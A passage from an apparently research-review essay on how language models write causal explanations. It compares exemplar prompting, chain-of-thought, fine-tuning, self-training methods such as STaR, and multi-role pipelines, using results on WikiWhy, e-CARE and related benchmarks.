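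Ho and colleagues conclude that much of the difficulty lies in producing the initial answer. Some of the rejected answers may have been reasonable alternatives, since many effects have more than one cause. The 14% therefore mostly measures whether GPT-3 came up with the same cause as a Wikipedia editor, and is a poor measure of how well it could connect a cause with an effect.

### "B because A"

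Even with the cause in the prompt, GPT-3 often answered the question of why A leads to B with "B because A" in slightly different words. Ho and colleagues suggest that it may have memorised that A leads to B without learning why. They argue that it had not misunderstood the task, because it wrote fluently and the hand-picked exemplars contained no such mistake. It also succeeded on some pairs that looked hard and failed on some that looked easy.

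I don't think the evidence supports the memorisation explanation very well. A model that has memorised that A causes B should often be able to name A when asked why B happened, and GPT-3 rarely could. It may still have memorised the pairs it restated, but checking this would require comparing its answers in the two tasks pair by pair. Restating also requires no memory, since A and B are both in the prompt and the model only has to put "because" between them. One could test this with invented causes and effects. If a model restates those as often as real ones, memorisation can't be the main reason.

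The exemplars also encourage restatement more than Ho and colleagues suggest. The one about aluminium ends by stating that the price changed because the technology improved, which is very close to "B because A". The one about maple buds adds a single general fact and then restates the effect. The four published exemplars also lack the warning against restatement that crowd workers saw, so GPT-3 may have had less guidance than the workers to avoid it.

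Some pairs also leave little to explain. Most people would find it obvious that a tight deadline makes a writer feel pressured, and if asked why, they would say roughly "he felt pressured because he had little time." A rater might prefer an explanation with more steps, but it would mostly spell out what "pressure" means.

At the time, GPT-3's explanations were often restatements on other tasks too. Raters in the study by Wiegreffe and colleagues scored explanations on whether they added new information, with 1 as the best score. GPT-3 averaged 0.1 on the everyday questions, while one set of human-written explanations averaged 0.6. These scores barely correlated with whether raters found an explanation acceptable overall (0.05, compared with 0.31 for grammar). If the WikiWhy raters also accepted explanations that added little new information, some of the 66% may be restatements too.

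Gaps in GPT-3's knowledge surely explain some of the failures. But a restatement alone doesn't show whether the model lacked knowledge of the mechanism, had no cue to give it, or had nothing to add. A follow-up question such as "How exactly?" would help distinguish these cases.

### What a model takes from the examples

Researchers test what exemplars contribute by corrupting them in specific ways and measuring how much worse the model does. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) did this for classification and multiple-choice tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive or negative. They put 16 labelled examples in the prompt and replaced the labels with random ones, so a positive review might be labelled "negative". Across 26 datasets and six language models, including GPT-3, performance fell by at most about 5 points.

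Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences usually lowered them by 3 to 16 points. When the models were used in the ordinary way, replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16. The models had already learned, more or less, what makes a review positive, so the examples seem to have helped mainly by showing what kind of text to expect, which answers were possible and how to lay them out.

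Causal explanation has no fixed list of answers, so exemplars with written reasoning are a closer comparison. In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) tested such exemplars on text-davinci-002, the same model that Ho and colleagues used. In one exemplar, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The question is how many are left. The correct reasoning adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid version starts from the sister having 10 more chocolates than Leah, adds 35 to get 45, then subtracts an unexplained 6 to get 39.

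They also shuffled the order of the reasoning, and in another version replaced it with reasoning about a different problem, such as how long Patricia's hair needs to be. They tested these prompts on GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems, and Bamboogle, which has questions that combine two facts. GSM8K scores are the percentage of right answers, and Bamboogle scores measure word overlap with the right answer.

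| Reasoning in the exemplars | GSM8K | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|
| None, only answers | 15.4 | 20.6 |
| Correct | 48.5 | 45.2 |
| Invalid, but on topic and in order | 39.5 | 39.4 |
| Out of order | 23.1 | 33.8 |
| About a different problem | 11.0 | 23.9 |

On GSM8K, the model scores 15.4 when the exemplars contain no reasoning. Correct reasoning adds 33.1 points and invalid reasoning adds 24.1, so invalid exemplars preserve about 73% of the improvement. On Bamboogle they preserve 76%. About a quarter of the benefit therefore seems to depend on whether the reasoning is valid. Wang and colleagues emphasise that invalid exemplars preserve over 80% of the performance, which is correct but includes what the model would have scored without any reasoning in the exemplars.

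When the model reached the right answer after exemplars with invalid reasoning, its own reasoning was almost always sound, so it had not copied the bad logic. But after exemplars whose reasoning was about a different problem, 15 of 20 sampled answers also went off topic, often to stock subjects such as cats and dogs. The model copied the general pattern of working step by step from the question and supplied the arithmetic itself.

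*Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (2023) repeats the test on the stronger models ChatGPT and GPT-4. Their accuracy barely changed when the exemplars contained invalid reasoning.

Arithmetic may be a special case, since a model can often recognise a sensible calculation whatever the exemplars contain. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Text and Patterns*, also tested Google's PaLM on a task that depends on everyday facts, judging whether sentences like "Jamal Murray was perfect from the line" are plausible. The reasoning in the exemplar is that Murray plays basketball and that being perfect from the line is part of basketball. PaLM got 93.67% right with exemplars like this and 71.08% with exemplars that gave only answers.

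When the exemplars contained the wrong sport, accuracy fell to 46.02%, worse than guessing. Wrong equations in the arithmetic exemplars had lowered accuracy by only about 3 points. Even rewriting the sports exemplars in the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars* ("A basketball player Jamal Murray is") reduced accuracy to 68.26%.

WikiWhy is closer to the sports task than to arithmetic because its steps are facts written in ordinary sentences. A bad exemplar could do more harm on WikiWhy than the arithmetic results suggest. The steps are also the answer, so any clumsy writing the model picks up from the exemplars appears in the text that raters judge.

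The best direct evidence for this comes from Wiegreffe and colleagues, who compared two sets of exemplars for the same questions, one written by crowd workers and the other written carefully by the researchers. For the dataset with the poorest crowd-written explanations, raters preferred the GPT-3 explanations based on the researchers' exemplars in 79.6% of cases and those based on the crowd's in 6.9%. The gap was much smaller for a dataset with better crowd explanations, at 42.4% to 30.8%. GPT-3 also copied a typing error, writing that rivers flow "trough" valleys.

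Exemplars can also make an explanation shorter and less complete. One case in *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?* (2025) concerns a man who leans against a pay phone and reads a paper. Without exemplars, Google's Gemma 2 explained that leaning implies standing and that reading a paper suggests holding it. With exemplars, it wrote only that the paper could be a newspaper. This single example illustrates how a model can match the length of the exemplars and leave out a useful step.

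### Do examples still help?

In 2022, worked examples were often the most reliable way to get a model to reason step by step. Developers have since trained models on large amounts of such reasoning, and most models now write the steps without being shown how. Worked examples may no longer add anything, and for mathematics they mostly don't.

Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, found that part of the apparent benefit of worked examples came from a grading problem. A common program for scoring GSM8K took the last number in the model's output as its answer. Models without examples often put the answer in a box, as instructed, and the program sometimes picked the wrong number. Examples led models to use a layout the program could read correctly. With the program fixed, strong models such as Alibaba's Qwen2.5 did about as well or better without examples.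 Replacing half of the examples' text with "XXX" usually made little difference. Older and smaller models, such as Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, still clearly benefited from the examples.

Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on GSM8K. They compared prompts with the question alone, the question followed by "Let's think step by step", examples from the dataset, and examples that the model had solved correctly itself. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, using the best result for each type of example.

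| Model | Bare question | "Step by step" | Dataset exemplars | Own exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral | 83.8 | 86.1 | 74.2 | 85.5 |
| Qwen2.5 | 88.6 | 90.9 | 87.6 | 91.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 67.3 | 81.4 | 80.3 | 84.4 |

Dataset exemplars lowered the score of Mathstral, which Mistral trained specially for mathematics, by almost 10 points. Using the model's own solutions as exemplars lowered it very little, so the unfamiliar style probably caused the drop, rather than exemplars as such. Pushkin and colleagues report 83.4% as the best result for Qwen2.5 with dataset exemplars, but their table lists a setting that reached 87.6%, a loss of only 1 point. Llama 3.1, the least specialised of the three, gained a lot from dataset exemplars but slightly more from the one-sentence instruction.

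Here too, scores depended heavily on how answers were extracted. With one dataset exemplar, Qwen2.5 scored 3.0% when the grading program looked for the dataset's answer marker and 86.9% when the researchers asked the model to state its final answer.

Models trained to reason at length can do even worse with worked examples. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) used high-quality solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as exemplars and found that accuracy fell as they added more. The exemplars helped when the model first turned them into general insights and then applied those insights to the new problem. This procedure raised GPT-4.1's score on a hard mathematics competition by 14 points.

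Results outside mathematics are more mixed. On text classification in *TextReasoningBench* (2026), four exemplars typically improved GPT-5.2 by 1 to 3%, and by almost 4% on sarcasm, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B often gained more than 10%. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tests rules that generally hold but have exceptions, such as "birds fly". Explanations in WikiWhy and e-CARE rely on many such rules. Exemplars made little difference to most of the strong models, though Claude 3 Opus lost 6.81 points.

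In *PhysFieldBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about physical fields such as heat and flow, adding two examples to the prompt helped Gemini 3 Flash on six tasks and hurt it on eight. Its average score fell slightly, from 24.67 to 23.03. In *Absurd World* (2026), examples consistently lowered accuracy on puzzles with altered rules. The paper suggests that the models were unfamiliar with this style of prompting, but that seems unlikely for such a common technique.

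Exemplars remain important for base models, which are trained to continue text, with little or no training in following instructions. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), which describes one such model, reports that scores varied widely with the quality and length of the exemplars. Longer exemplars generally helped on a standard mathematics test. On harder problems, the developers left exemplars out because including them could limit how long the model reasoned.

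None of these studies tests causal explanation, so I am extrapolating from them. I expect a current model to write sensible steps between coal and sick leave without examples. The prompt might still need to specify how many steps the reader wants, but an instruction can probably do that as well as four examples can. Examples from WikiWhy could still raise a model's F1 by changing only its style, which is a reason to distrust comparisons in which only one of the models had examples.

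### Why intermediate steps can help

If the exemplars mainly set the format, the steps come from what the model learned in training. Writing the steps down gives the model no new facts, so it isn't obvious why it helps. In *Why think step by step?*, Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) propose that it helps because each training document covers only a few closely related things. The model therefore learns many short links, and has to join them to connect things that don't appear together.

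Suppose A means that a town burns a lot of coal, B that its air is dirty, and C that many people miss work. Some documents in the training data mention A and B, others mention B and C, and none mentions A and C together. The model has learned these (invented) probabilities:

- The air is dirty in 80% of towns that burn a lot of coal and in 20% of the others.
- Many people miss work in 50% of towns with dirty air and in 10% of towns with clean air.

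To get from A to C, the model can go through both possible values of B:

P(C | A) = P(C | B) × P(B | A) + P(C | not B) × P(not B | A)

This gives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.42. For towns without much coal, the same calculation gives 0.18. If half of all towns burn a lot of coal, the overall frequency of C is 0.30. A model that answers directly has had no training examples with A and C together, so it may give 0.30 for every town and miss the connection between coal and absence.

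The calculation works only if coal affects absence through dirty air alone. If coal towns also have more mining accidents, B doesn't capture the whole effect and the estimate will be too low.

Prystawski and colleagues prove a version of this for variables in a chain, where the training data contain only neighbouring pairs. They assume a training objective that includes a pull towards treating all values as equally likely. For two variables that never occur together, nothing counteracts this pull, so the direct estimate is uniform, or 0.5 in the coal example. The estimate through the intermediate variables is a mixture:

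λ × true probability + (1 − λ) × uniform probability

where λ is between 0 and 1. Its squared bias is (1 − λ)² times that of the direct estimate. With λ = 0.9, the estimate for coal towns would be 0.428, and the squared bias would be a hundredth as large.

The researchers then trained small language models from scratch on artificial data. Each dataset came from a network of 100 yes-or-no variables, some of which influenced others. A training sample usually included only variables close to one another in the network, and certain strongly related pairs never appeared together. The models estimated the relation between such pairs much better if they first generated values for variables in between, but generating values for irrelevant variables didn't help. It made little difference whether the researchers or the model chose the variables in between.

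The benefit also disappeared when almost all variables appeared in every sample, or when the samples grouped together variables that had little influence on each other. And if two variables had often occurred together in training, the models could estimate their relation directly with almost no error. (When the models did have to answer directly about a pair they had never seen together, their answers tended towards the overall frequency, like the 0.30 above.)

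Experiments with larger models support part of this account. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned models including GPT-4o on invented facts, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models learned the separate facts very well. When asked where Russ's spouse was born, they usually answered correctly if they could write out the intermediate step, but did no better than chance if they had to answer immediately. However, they could answer immediately if both facts had appeared in the same training document.

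The same was true to some extent when one fact was invented and the model already knew the other from its original training. For example, a model that had learned that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python could often name the creator of Kevin's favourite language at once. So models can sometimes join facts from separate documents without writing out the step, and locality can't be the full explanation.

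In WikiWhy the model also knows the effect, which makes the missing step easier to guess. In the coal example, the probability of dirty air given both coal and absence is

P(B | A, C) = P(B | A) × P(C | B) / P(C | A) = 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.42 ≈ 0.95

compared with 0.8 given coal alone. A good intermediate step is one that the cause makes likely and that in turn makes the effect likely. A model can find it from two short links even if it has never read about the whole connection. The exemplars only need to make clear that it should write the step down. (Prystawski and colleagues note that their account fits prompting without exemplars better, since it doesn't cover what a model takes from examples.)

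But WikiWhy partly reverses the situation they describe. Its causes and effects come from the same passage, so a model may well have seen them together, while writers tend to leave out intermediate steps that any reader can fill in. Wikipedia's editors, for example, have little reason to mention that sick people cannot work. For pairs like these, the suggestion that GPT-3 had learned the relation but not the mechanism is at least plausible, though the obvious links probably appear in plenty of other texts.

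## How are models trained to write the steps, and how do they compare with prompted ones?

On WikiWhy, the fine-tuned GPT-2 did far worse than the prompted GPT-3, even though fine-tuning gives a model thousands of solved examples and GPT-3's prompt contained only four. The two models differed in so many other ways that one cannot tell from their scores which method is better. Later studies that tried both methods on the same or closely related models had more mixed results.

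### What fine-tuning rewards

During fine-tuning, the model reads the cause C, the effect E and then the human explanation, one token at a time. At each position, the training software looks up the probability that the model gave to the token the annotator actually wrote. For an explanation with tokens x₁ to xₙ, the loss is

L = −[log p(x₁ | C, E) + log p(x₂ | C, E, x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | C, E, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

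where log is the natural logarithm. A token to which the model gave a probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss, one at 0.5 adds 0.69, and one at 0.01 adds 4.6. The software changes the weights slightly to lower the loss and works through the whole collection in this way, usually several times.

Suppose an annotator wrote "Burning coal pollutes the air", and after "Burning coal" the model gives "pollutes" a probability of 0.4, "dirties" 0.3 and "warms" 0.2. Training raises the probability of "pollutes" and lowers the other two. "Dirties" would have led to the same mechanism and "warms" to a different one, but the loss penalizes both because the annotator wrote neither. It pushes harder against "dirties" than "warms", because the push on each rejected token is proportional to the probability the model gave it.

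The loss therefore rewards the annotator's wording directly and the right mechanism only indirectly. The indirect reward can still matter a great deal. If many annotators describe in different words how smoke makes people ill, a model that has learned the connection will predict all of their sentences better. But it can learn a connection only from the examples that involve it, while every example teaches the general style. WikiWhy's training set has 7,397 explanations of about 25 tokens each, or about 187,000 tokens in total, roughly the length of a long novel. A model can learn a style from that much text, but it is very little for learning how the world works across 11 topics.

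Even a perfectly trained model would reproduce the annotators' faults, because the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often annotators write each explanation. Ho and colleagues point out that if restatements had slipped into the training set, a fine-tuned model might have learned to restate from them.

### Two trained models on e-CARE

Du and colleagues trained two models on e-CARE's one-sentence explanations. The first was a GRU (gated recurrent unit) network, an older design that reads a text word by word and updates a running summary. It started with ready-made word vectors but no other knowledge of language. The second was the base-sized GPT-2, which OpenAI had already trained on a large amount of web text. Both models went through the e-CARE training data ten times.

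Three workers then judged 200 explanations from each model. They found none of the GRU's explanations valid, compared with 20.0% of GPT-2's and 89.5% of the human ones. Both models had seen the same e-CARE explanations equally often, so GPT-2's advantage must come from its design, its size or, most likely, its earlier training.

GPT-2 looks much better than the GRU by word overlap, with a BLEU score of 32.0 against 18.7, close to the 35.5 of human-written explanations. GPT-2 had learned to write sentences that resemble e-CARE explanations, which is what the loss rewards. In one example, pneumonia spreads through an area and many people die of it. The human explanation is that pneumonia is the most common infectious disease leading to death. GPT-2 wrote that it is a leading infectious disease caused by a bacterium called *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. This sounds like a textbook sentence, but the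 bacterium is an unusual cause of pneumonia and the sentence doesn't mention death.

Du and colleagues also trained a GPT-2 to do two things at once: choose the right cause or effect from two candidates, and explain the choice. Its loss was a weighted sum,

L = 0.9 × L(choice) + 0.1 × L(explanation)

Raters found 26.5% of this model's explanations valid, and its accuracy at choosing rose from 69.5% to 71.1%. Du and colleagues conclude that each task helps with the other. That may be true, but with 200 rated explanations per model, the margin of error on the 6.5-point gain in valid explanations is about 8 points. Chance could also produce an accuracy gain of about this size.

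### GPT-2 against GPT-3 on WikiWhy

Ho and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on WikiWhy's training set and added markers to distinguish the parts of its input. They prompted GPT-3 with only the four exemplars. The table compares the two models' results under greedy decoding.

| | GPT-2, fine-tuned | GPT-3, four exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10% | 66% |
| Valid | 52% | 96% |
| Fluent | 86% | 100% |
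| Concise | 88% | 68% |
| Preferred to the reference | 4% | 8% |
| Reference preferred | 92% | 58% |
| Unordered F1 | 0.220 | 0.366 |
| Ordered F1 | 0.204 | 0.329 |

The 56-point gap in correctness has a margin of error of about 16 points, so it is real despite the small samples. GPT-3 mostly failed by leaving something out, whereas nearly half of GPT-2's explanations contained an illogical or untrue statement.

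GPT-2 did better only on concision, and Ho and colleagues attribute this more to GPT-3's tendency to add definitions than to a strength of GPT-2. The figures support this. Raters judged 88% of GPT-2's explanations concise, which also requires completeness, but that many can hardly have been complete if only 10% were accepted as correct. The raters must have looked mainly for superfluous material. Precision and recall fit this reading. GPT-2's recall (0.196) was lower than its precision (0.249), as is usual when a text omits ideas, while GPT-3's recall (0.388) was higher than its precision (0.347).

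GPT-2's F1 scores on the seven most frequent topics in WikiWhy showed no tendency to rise with the number of examples, which suggests that the training examples taught it little about their subjects. It scored lowest on media (0.161), the second-largest topic with almost 1,800 entries, and highest on the arts (0.256), which has fewer than 600. GPT-3 scored higher than GPT-2 on all seven. Some of these topics have only a few dozen test entries, so their exact order means little.

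### What else differed between the two models

A fair comparison of the methods requires four results, one for each model with each method. Ho and colleagues report two of them. They did not test GPT-2 with exemplars or fine-tune GPT-3, so we can't tell how much training improved GPT-2 or how it would have affected GPT-3. *STaR* (2022), a paper on training models with their own reasoning, reports that GPT-2 was too weak for that method even in arithmetic, because the reasoning it wrote after a few exemplars gave it nothing useful to learn from. With exemplars alone, GPT-2 would probably have explained almost nothing in WikiWhy correctly, so even 10% was probably an improvement.

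The most obvious difference between GPT-2 and GPT-3 is size. Ho and colleagues do not say which version of GPT-2 they used, but the largest has 1.5 billion weights, while the original GPT-3 has 175 billion. OpenAI also left Wikipedia out of GPT-2's training text but included it in GPT-3's, so GPT-3 was much more likely to have been trained on the articles used to build WikiWhy.

The version of GPT-3 that Ho and colleagues used, text-davinci-002, had also been fine-tuned. According to OpenAI documentation quoted in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the company fine-tuned it on demonstrations written by people and on model outputs that human labellers had scored 7 out of 7. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, said those outputs came from a mix of previously trained models, with few if any from base models. OpenAI has not released the full set of demonstrations, so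 outsiders can't tell how many explained why something happened.

The model text-davinci-002 was also trained on a great deal of program code. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2025) note in *Eliciting and Improving the Causal Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models* that it descends from code-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's code-writing model Codex.

GPT-3's 66% is therefore a result of both training and elicitation. OpenAI had fine-tuned text-davinci-002 to imitate good answers, much as Ho and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, but on a far wider range of tasks. The WikiWhy experiment compares a small model fine-tuned on a narrow task with a large one fine-tuned on many tasks and prompted with four exemplars.

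To separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of prompting, researchers would have to start from a single base model. They would give one copy example explanations in its prompt, fine-tune another on the same kind of explanations, and have people rate how well both explain the same cause-effect pairs. WikiWhy's topics would allow a stricter test, in which the model trains on ten topics and explains pairs from the eleventh. A third copy, fine-tuned on explanations matched to the wrong pairs, would show how much of any gain comes from learning the style of the explanations.

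### Both methods on the same model

Liu and colleagues come fairly close to this design. In one of their tasks, which resembles causal explanation, the model reads the first and last sentences of a short story and writes an event in between that brings about the ending. One story begins with Scott loving his trumpet and ends with his father buying him a new one for his birthday. A model might write that the old trumpet had broken. Each story has about four human-written answers for comparison.

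Researchers suspected that code shows causal structure more clearly than prose, since an "if" statement makes one thing depend on another. So they wrote the task of finding a story's missing event as a small program. The program runs the story's opening, then runs the ending if the missing event happens. Each event has its own function, with the sentence describing it as a comment, and the model fills in the comment for the missing event.

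They also fine-tuned three models with 7 billion weights on 4,085 programming exercises whose solutions contain conditional statements. One exercise is to check whether a text consists only of letters. None of the exercises are about people or stories. The models went through the exercises once in batches of 128, so their weights were updated only about 32 times.

The table gives CIDEr scores on the story task. CIDEr measures overlap with the human answers and gives rare words more weight. The fine-tuned models got the instruction in ordinary words, without an example.

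| Model | Instruction in words | Code prompt | Words plus one exemplar | Fine-tuned on code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 44.0 | 50.3 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| Qwen1.5 | 57.8 | 56.9 | 65.4 | 68.7 |
| DeepSeek | 69.7 | 67.9 | 68.0 | 73.9 |

Fine-tuning improved all three models. A single exemplar in the prompt helped Llama 2 just as much, gave Qwen1.5 most of the gain from fine-tuning, and did not help DeepSeek.

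In a second task, the models had to adapt a story's ending after a change to its events. One exemplar worked at least as well as fine-tuning for all three models, most clearly for Qwen1.5, whose BLEU score was 0.0 with the instruction alone, 52.4 after fine-tuning and 63.4 with one exemplar. The score of zero suggests that the model had not produced the kind of text the task required, which one example can quickly correct.

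Liu and colleagues conclude that training on conditional statements improves causal reasoning. As evidence, they report that copies trained on a random sample of exercises from the same collection improved less when the instructions were in words. However, the largest gain in most settings came from the first fifth of the data, about 800 exercises and six or seven updates. A model can learn very little about the world from so few programming exercises, although it could learn to follow instructions more closely. The scores also measure only similarity to human answers, and people did not rate the fine-tuned models' output.

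For Mixtral, the larger model, raters preferred the events written from a code prompt in 31.5% of comparisons and those from an ordinary prompt in 21%, with ties in the rest.

One published example is relevant to GPT-3's habit of answering "B because A". Angie goes to a party at her best friend's house and decides to keep quiet about what she overheard. Given the instruction in words, text-davinci-002 repeated that Angie decided to keep quiet and added that she didn't want to cause drama. Given the code prompt, it wrote that she overheard her friend discussing a plan to murder her husband. The model could evidently invent a suitable event, but the first prompt did not elicit one. This is only one case, but it fits the suspicion that some of GPT-3's restatements on WikiWhy came from the prompt rather than missing knowledge.

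Models seem to vary in how much they use the logic of a code prompt. Liu and colleagues gave the functions meaningless names, then changed which event depended on which. On the story task, this lowered Codex's CIDEr score from 77.8 to 49.8. Llama 2's score hardly changed (47.4 to 47.8), so that model had probably relied mostly on the sentences themselves.

### Judging causes instead of explaining them

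More studies test a simpler task, in which a model only has to say whether one thing causes another. The answer is right or wrong, so nobody has to rate explanations. Fine-tuned models often do clearly better than prompted ones.

Susanti and Holsmoelle (2025), in *Prompting or Fine-tuning?*, gave models sentences mentioning two things, such as a gene and a disease, and asked whether the relation between them is causal. They prompted OpenAI models of the GPT-3.5 generation, fine-tuned GPT models through OpenAI's service, and fine-tuned versions of BERT, a much smaller Google model. Here, F1 combines the share of causal pairs that a model found with the share of its "causal" answers that were right. Each column gives the best result of its kind.

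| Subject of the sentences | Prompted GPT | Fine-tuned GPT | Fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genes and diseases | 64.2 | 74.1 | 83.9 |
| Drugs and side effects | 67.4 | 87.4 | 87.9 |
| Genes and other genes | 42.3 | 31.4 | 55.1 |
| General text | 80.8 | 96.8 | 93.0 |

A fine-tuned BERT beat the prompted GPT models on all four datasets, although it is far smaller. The fine-tuned GPT did worse than the prompted one only on pairs of genes. Prompted models still did worse than BERT when their prompts included solved examples. On drugs and side effects, a prompt with five examples scored 53.1, compared with 67.4 for the best prompt without examples.

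The prompted models' main error was labeling too many pairs causal. On genes and diseases, the best prompt found every causal pair, but about half of its "causal" labels were wrong. Susanti and Holsmoelle suggest that scientists often describe causation indirectly, with phrases such as "plays a role", and that a model learns from training examples which of these phrases count. If they are right, fine-tuning teaches a model what the annotators count as causal, which is very useful when the same annotators labeled the test. It would help less with explaining a causal link, which requires the model to come up with the mechanism.

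Fine-tuning can also fail badly. *PubMedCausal* (2026), a collection of biomedical texts with marked causes and effects, includes a test of whether models can detect causal statements. Fine-tuned models were usually more often correct when they labelled a statement causal, but a fine-tuned DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights found no causal statements with any of the prompts. The paper suggests that the training may have restricted the model to a narrow output pattern. Without fine-tuning, the same model had already failed a related task because its answers did not follow the required format.

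Fine-tuning can teach a model the phrasing of its training examples instead of a general method, so the model does worse when the wording changes. Corr2Cause, by Jin and colleagues, tests whether models can tell which causal claims follow from a set of correlations. For example, if A correlates with C, B correlates with C, and A and B are independent, does A directly cause C? Jin and colleagues fine-tuned models that did well on the test, but accuracy dropped drastically when the researchers renamed the variables or replaced "causes" with "affects".

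*Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation* (Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues, 2024) describes PC-SubQ, a general prompting method that breaks a standard algorithm for finding causes into eight sub-questions, each with its own worked examples. In the case of A, B and C, the model first links every pair of variables, then removes the link between A and B because they are independent. If C caused either of them, A and B would be correlated, so both remaining links must point to C. A therefore causes C, assuming, as the algorithm does, that no unmeasured variable is behind the correlations.

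PC-SubQ raised the F1 score of Google's PaLM 2 to 0.64, from 0.30 with ordinary worked examples. Renaming the variables did not lower the score, and rephrasing lowered it only slightly.

This is evidence that prompting can withstand rewording better than fine-tuning, although the two tests differed. Jin and colleagues reworded the test questions, whereas Sgouritsa and colleagues reworded the prompts and kept the questions unchanged. The comparison is still informative because both changes create a mismatch between the examples and the test. PaLM 2 also received the algorithm and had 16 calls per question to apply it, while the fine-tuned models had to find a method from the right answers alone. Some of the robustness probably comes from the algorithm, and a model fine-tuned on the algorithm's written-out steps might have it too.

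A procedure based on a fixed list of sub-questions is much harder to apply to WikiWhy. Such a list can't supply the steps from coal to sick leave, for example, because they depend on facts about lungs and workplaces.

### Training on explanations that models write

Human-written explanations are expensive, and crowd workers keep them short. Researchers can instead have a model write the training examples, either for itself or for a smaller model.

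*STaR*, short for "Self-Taught Reasoner", introduced a widely used method for training a model on its own reasoning. The method needs questions with known answers but only a few examples of written reasoning.

1. Prompt the model with a few solved examples, so that it writes out its reasoning and an answer to each question.
2. Keep the reasoning that ends in the right answer.
3. Where the answer was wrong, give the model the right one as a hint and have it write reasoning that leads there.
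4. Fine-tune the model on everything kept, then repeat.

According to *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), step 4 applies the ordinary fine-tuning loss to the model's own reasoning instead of a human's. The filter in step 2 makes the result better than if the model simply imitated itself. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes the gains as comparable to those from fine-tuning a model 30 times larger.

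Step 3 is nearly the same task as causal explanation, since the model is given the answer and writes the reasoning that leads to it. But the filter works poorly on this reasoning because, with the answer in the prompt, almost anything the model writes will end in that answer. For the coal pair, "Coal use leads to lost working days" would pass. *STaR* describes a similar problem with yes-or-no questions, where a model often gets the right answer by chance and its poor reasoning enters the training data.

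Training on causal explanations therefore needs some other filter, such as human raters, an LLM judge or a test of whether the explanation is useful. OpenAI used human raters for text-davinci-002, fine-tuning it on model outputs that scored 7 out of 7. So the "prompted" model in the WikiWhy experiment had already been trained with a similar method of sampling outputs and keeping the best.

V-STaR, a later version of STaR, also keeps the wrong solutions and uses them to train a verifier, a model that tells good solutions from bad ones. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits*, this improved accuracy on mathematics and programming by 4% to 17%. A verifier for causal explanations would need many examples that people had marked as good or bad, but the human ratings for WikiWhy and e-CARE cover only a few hundred.

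Quiet-STaR has the model generate short pieces of reasoning alongside each token it predicts in ordinary text. For cause-effect pairs, this might mean favouring steps that make the effect easier to predict from the cause. CEQ uses a similar idea. Steps that restate the effect would again be a problem, because they would make it easiest to predict.

Training on successes may also make models less well calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches their accuracy less closely. *EpiCaR* (2026), which uses the original method as a baseline, reports that the method often has this effect. This is plausible because the filter removes failures, which could help a model learn when to be less confident. In causal explanation, such a model might state a doubtful mechanism as firmly as a well-known one.

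Distillation trains a model on explanations written by a stronger model. In *Causal Distillation*, Muhebwa and Osman (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4 as the teacher and three models with fewer than 3 billion weights as students. Their dataset had 1,535 claims about the climate, each with evidence from Wikipedia and a label for whether the evidence supports the claim. GPT-4 explained in writing how the evidence bears on each claim, and the students learned to reproduce these explanations token by token.

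Muhebwa and Osman score each student by matching each of its sentences with the most similar sentence in GPT-4's explanation, matching each of GPT-4's sentences with the student's in the same way, and averaging the similarities. Sentence order doesn't affect the score. The three students scored 0.72, 0.68 and 0.62, where 1 is a perfect match. Even a poor match earns partial credit because the measure has no threshold, and like other similarity scores, it can miss a contradiction.

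Muhebwa and Osman acknowledge that a teacher model's explanations may contain biases and inconsistencies. Neither the training nor the score can correct for these, since both use GPT-4's text as the right answer. Their example of poor causal reasoning is a model that attributes the decline of polar bears to rising temperatures but omits the melting sea ice in between. If GPT-4 omitted the sea ice, a student model that also omitted it would probably score higher than one that included it.

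## Do outside knowledge, self-criticism and longer reasoning improve the explanations?

If a model leaves out a step such as the melting sea ice, researchers can try to improve its explanation without changing its weights. They can add relevant facts to the prompt, prompt the model again to criticize its first draft, or let it reason for longer before it answers. Each method has helped in some experiments, but the gains are often modest, and some depend on how the explanations are graded.

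### One model in five roles

He and colleagues designed LEGO to correct a kind of mistake they saw in models' explanations of WikiWhy entries. One entry concerns the seventh Ming Treasure Voyage, a Chinese expedition of the 1430s. The cause is that the fleet was sailing home under favourable conditions and running before the southwest monsoon, and the effect is that it did not stop at Ceylon or southern India. The explanation from both text-davinci-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo was that the ships were making good time and had no need to stop. The reference explanation was that a monsoon was striking the region and the fleet wanted to avoid the storm.

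He and colleagues think the models reasoned only forwards, from "favourable conditions" to the nearest association, and ignored the places named in the effect. LEGO therefore works from both ends. It uses one language model in five roles:

1. The Cause Analyst picks out things in the cause that need background, such as the homeward voyage, and asks about them.
2. The Effect Analyst does the same for the effect, here by asking about Ceylon, southern India and the monsoon.
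3. The Knowledge Master answers their questions.
4. The Explainer drafts an explanation, using the same four exemplars as Ho and colleagues.
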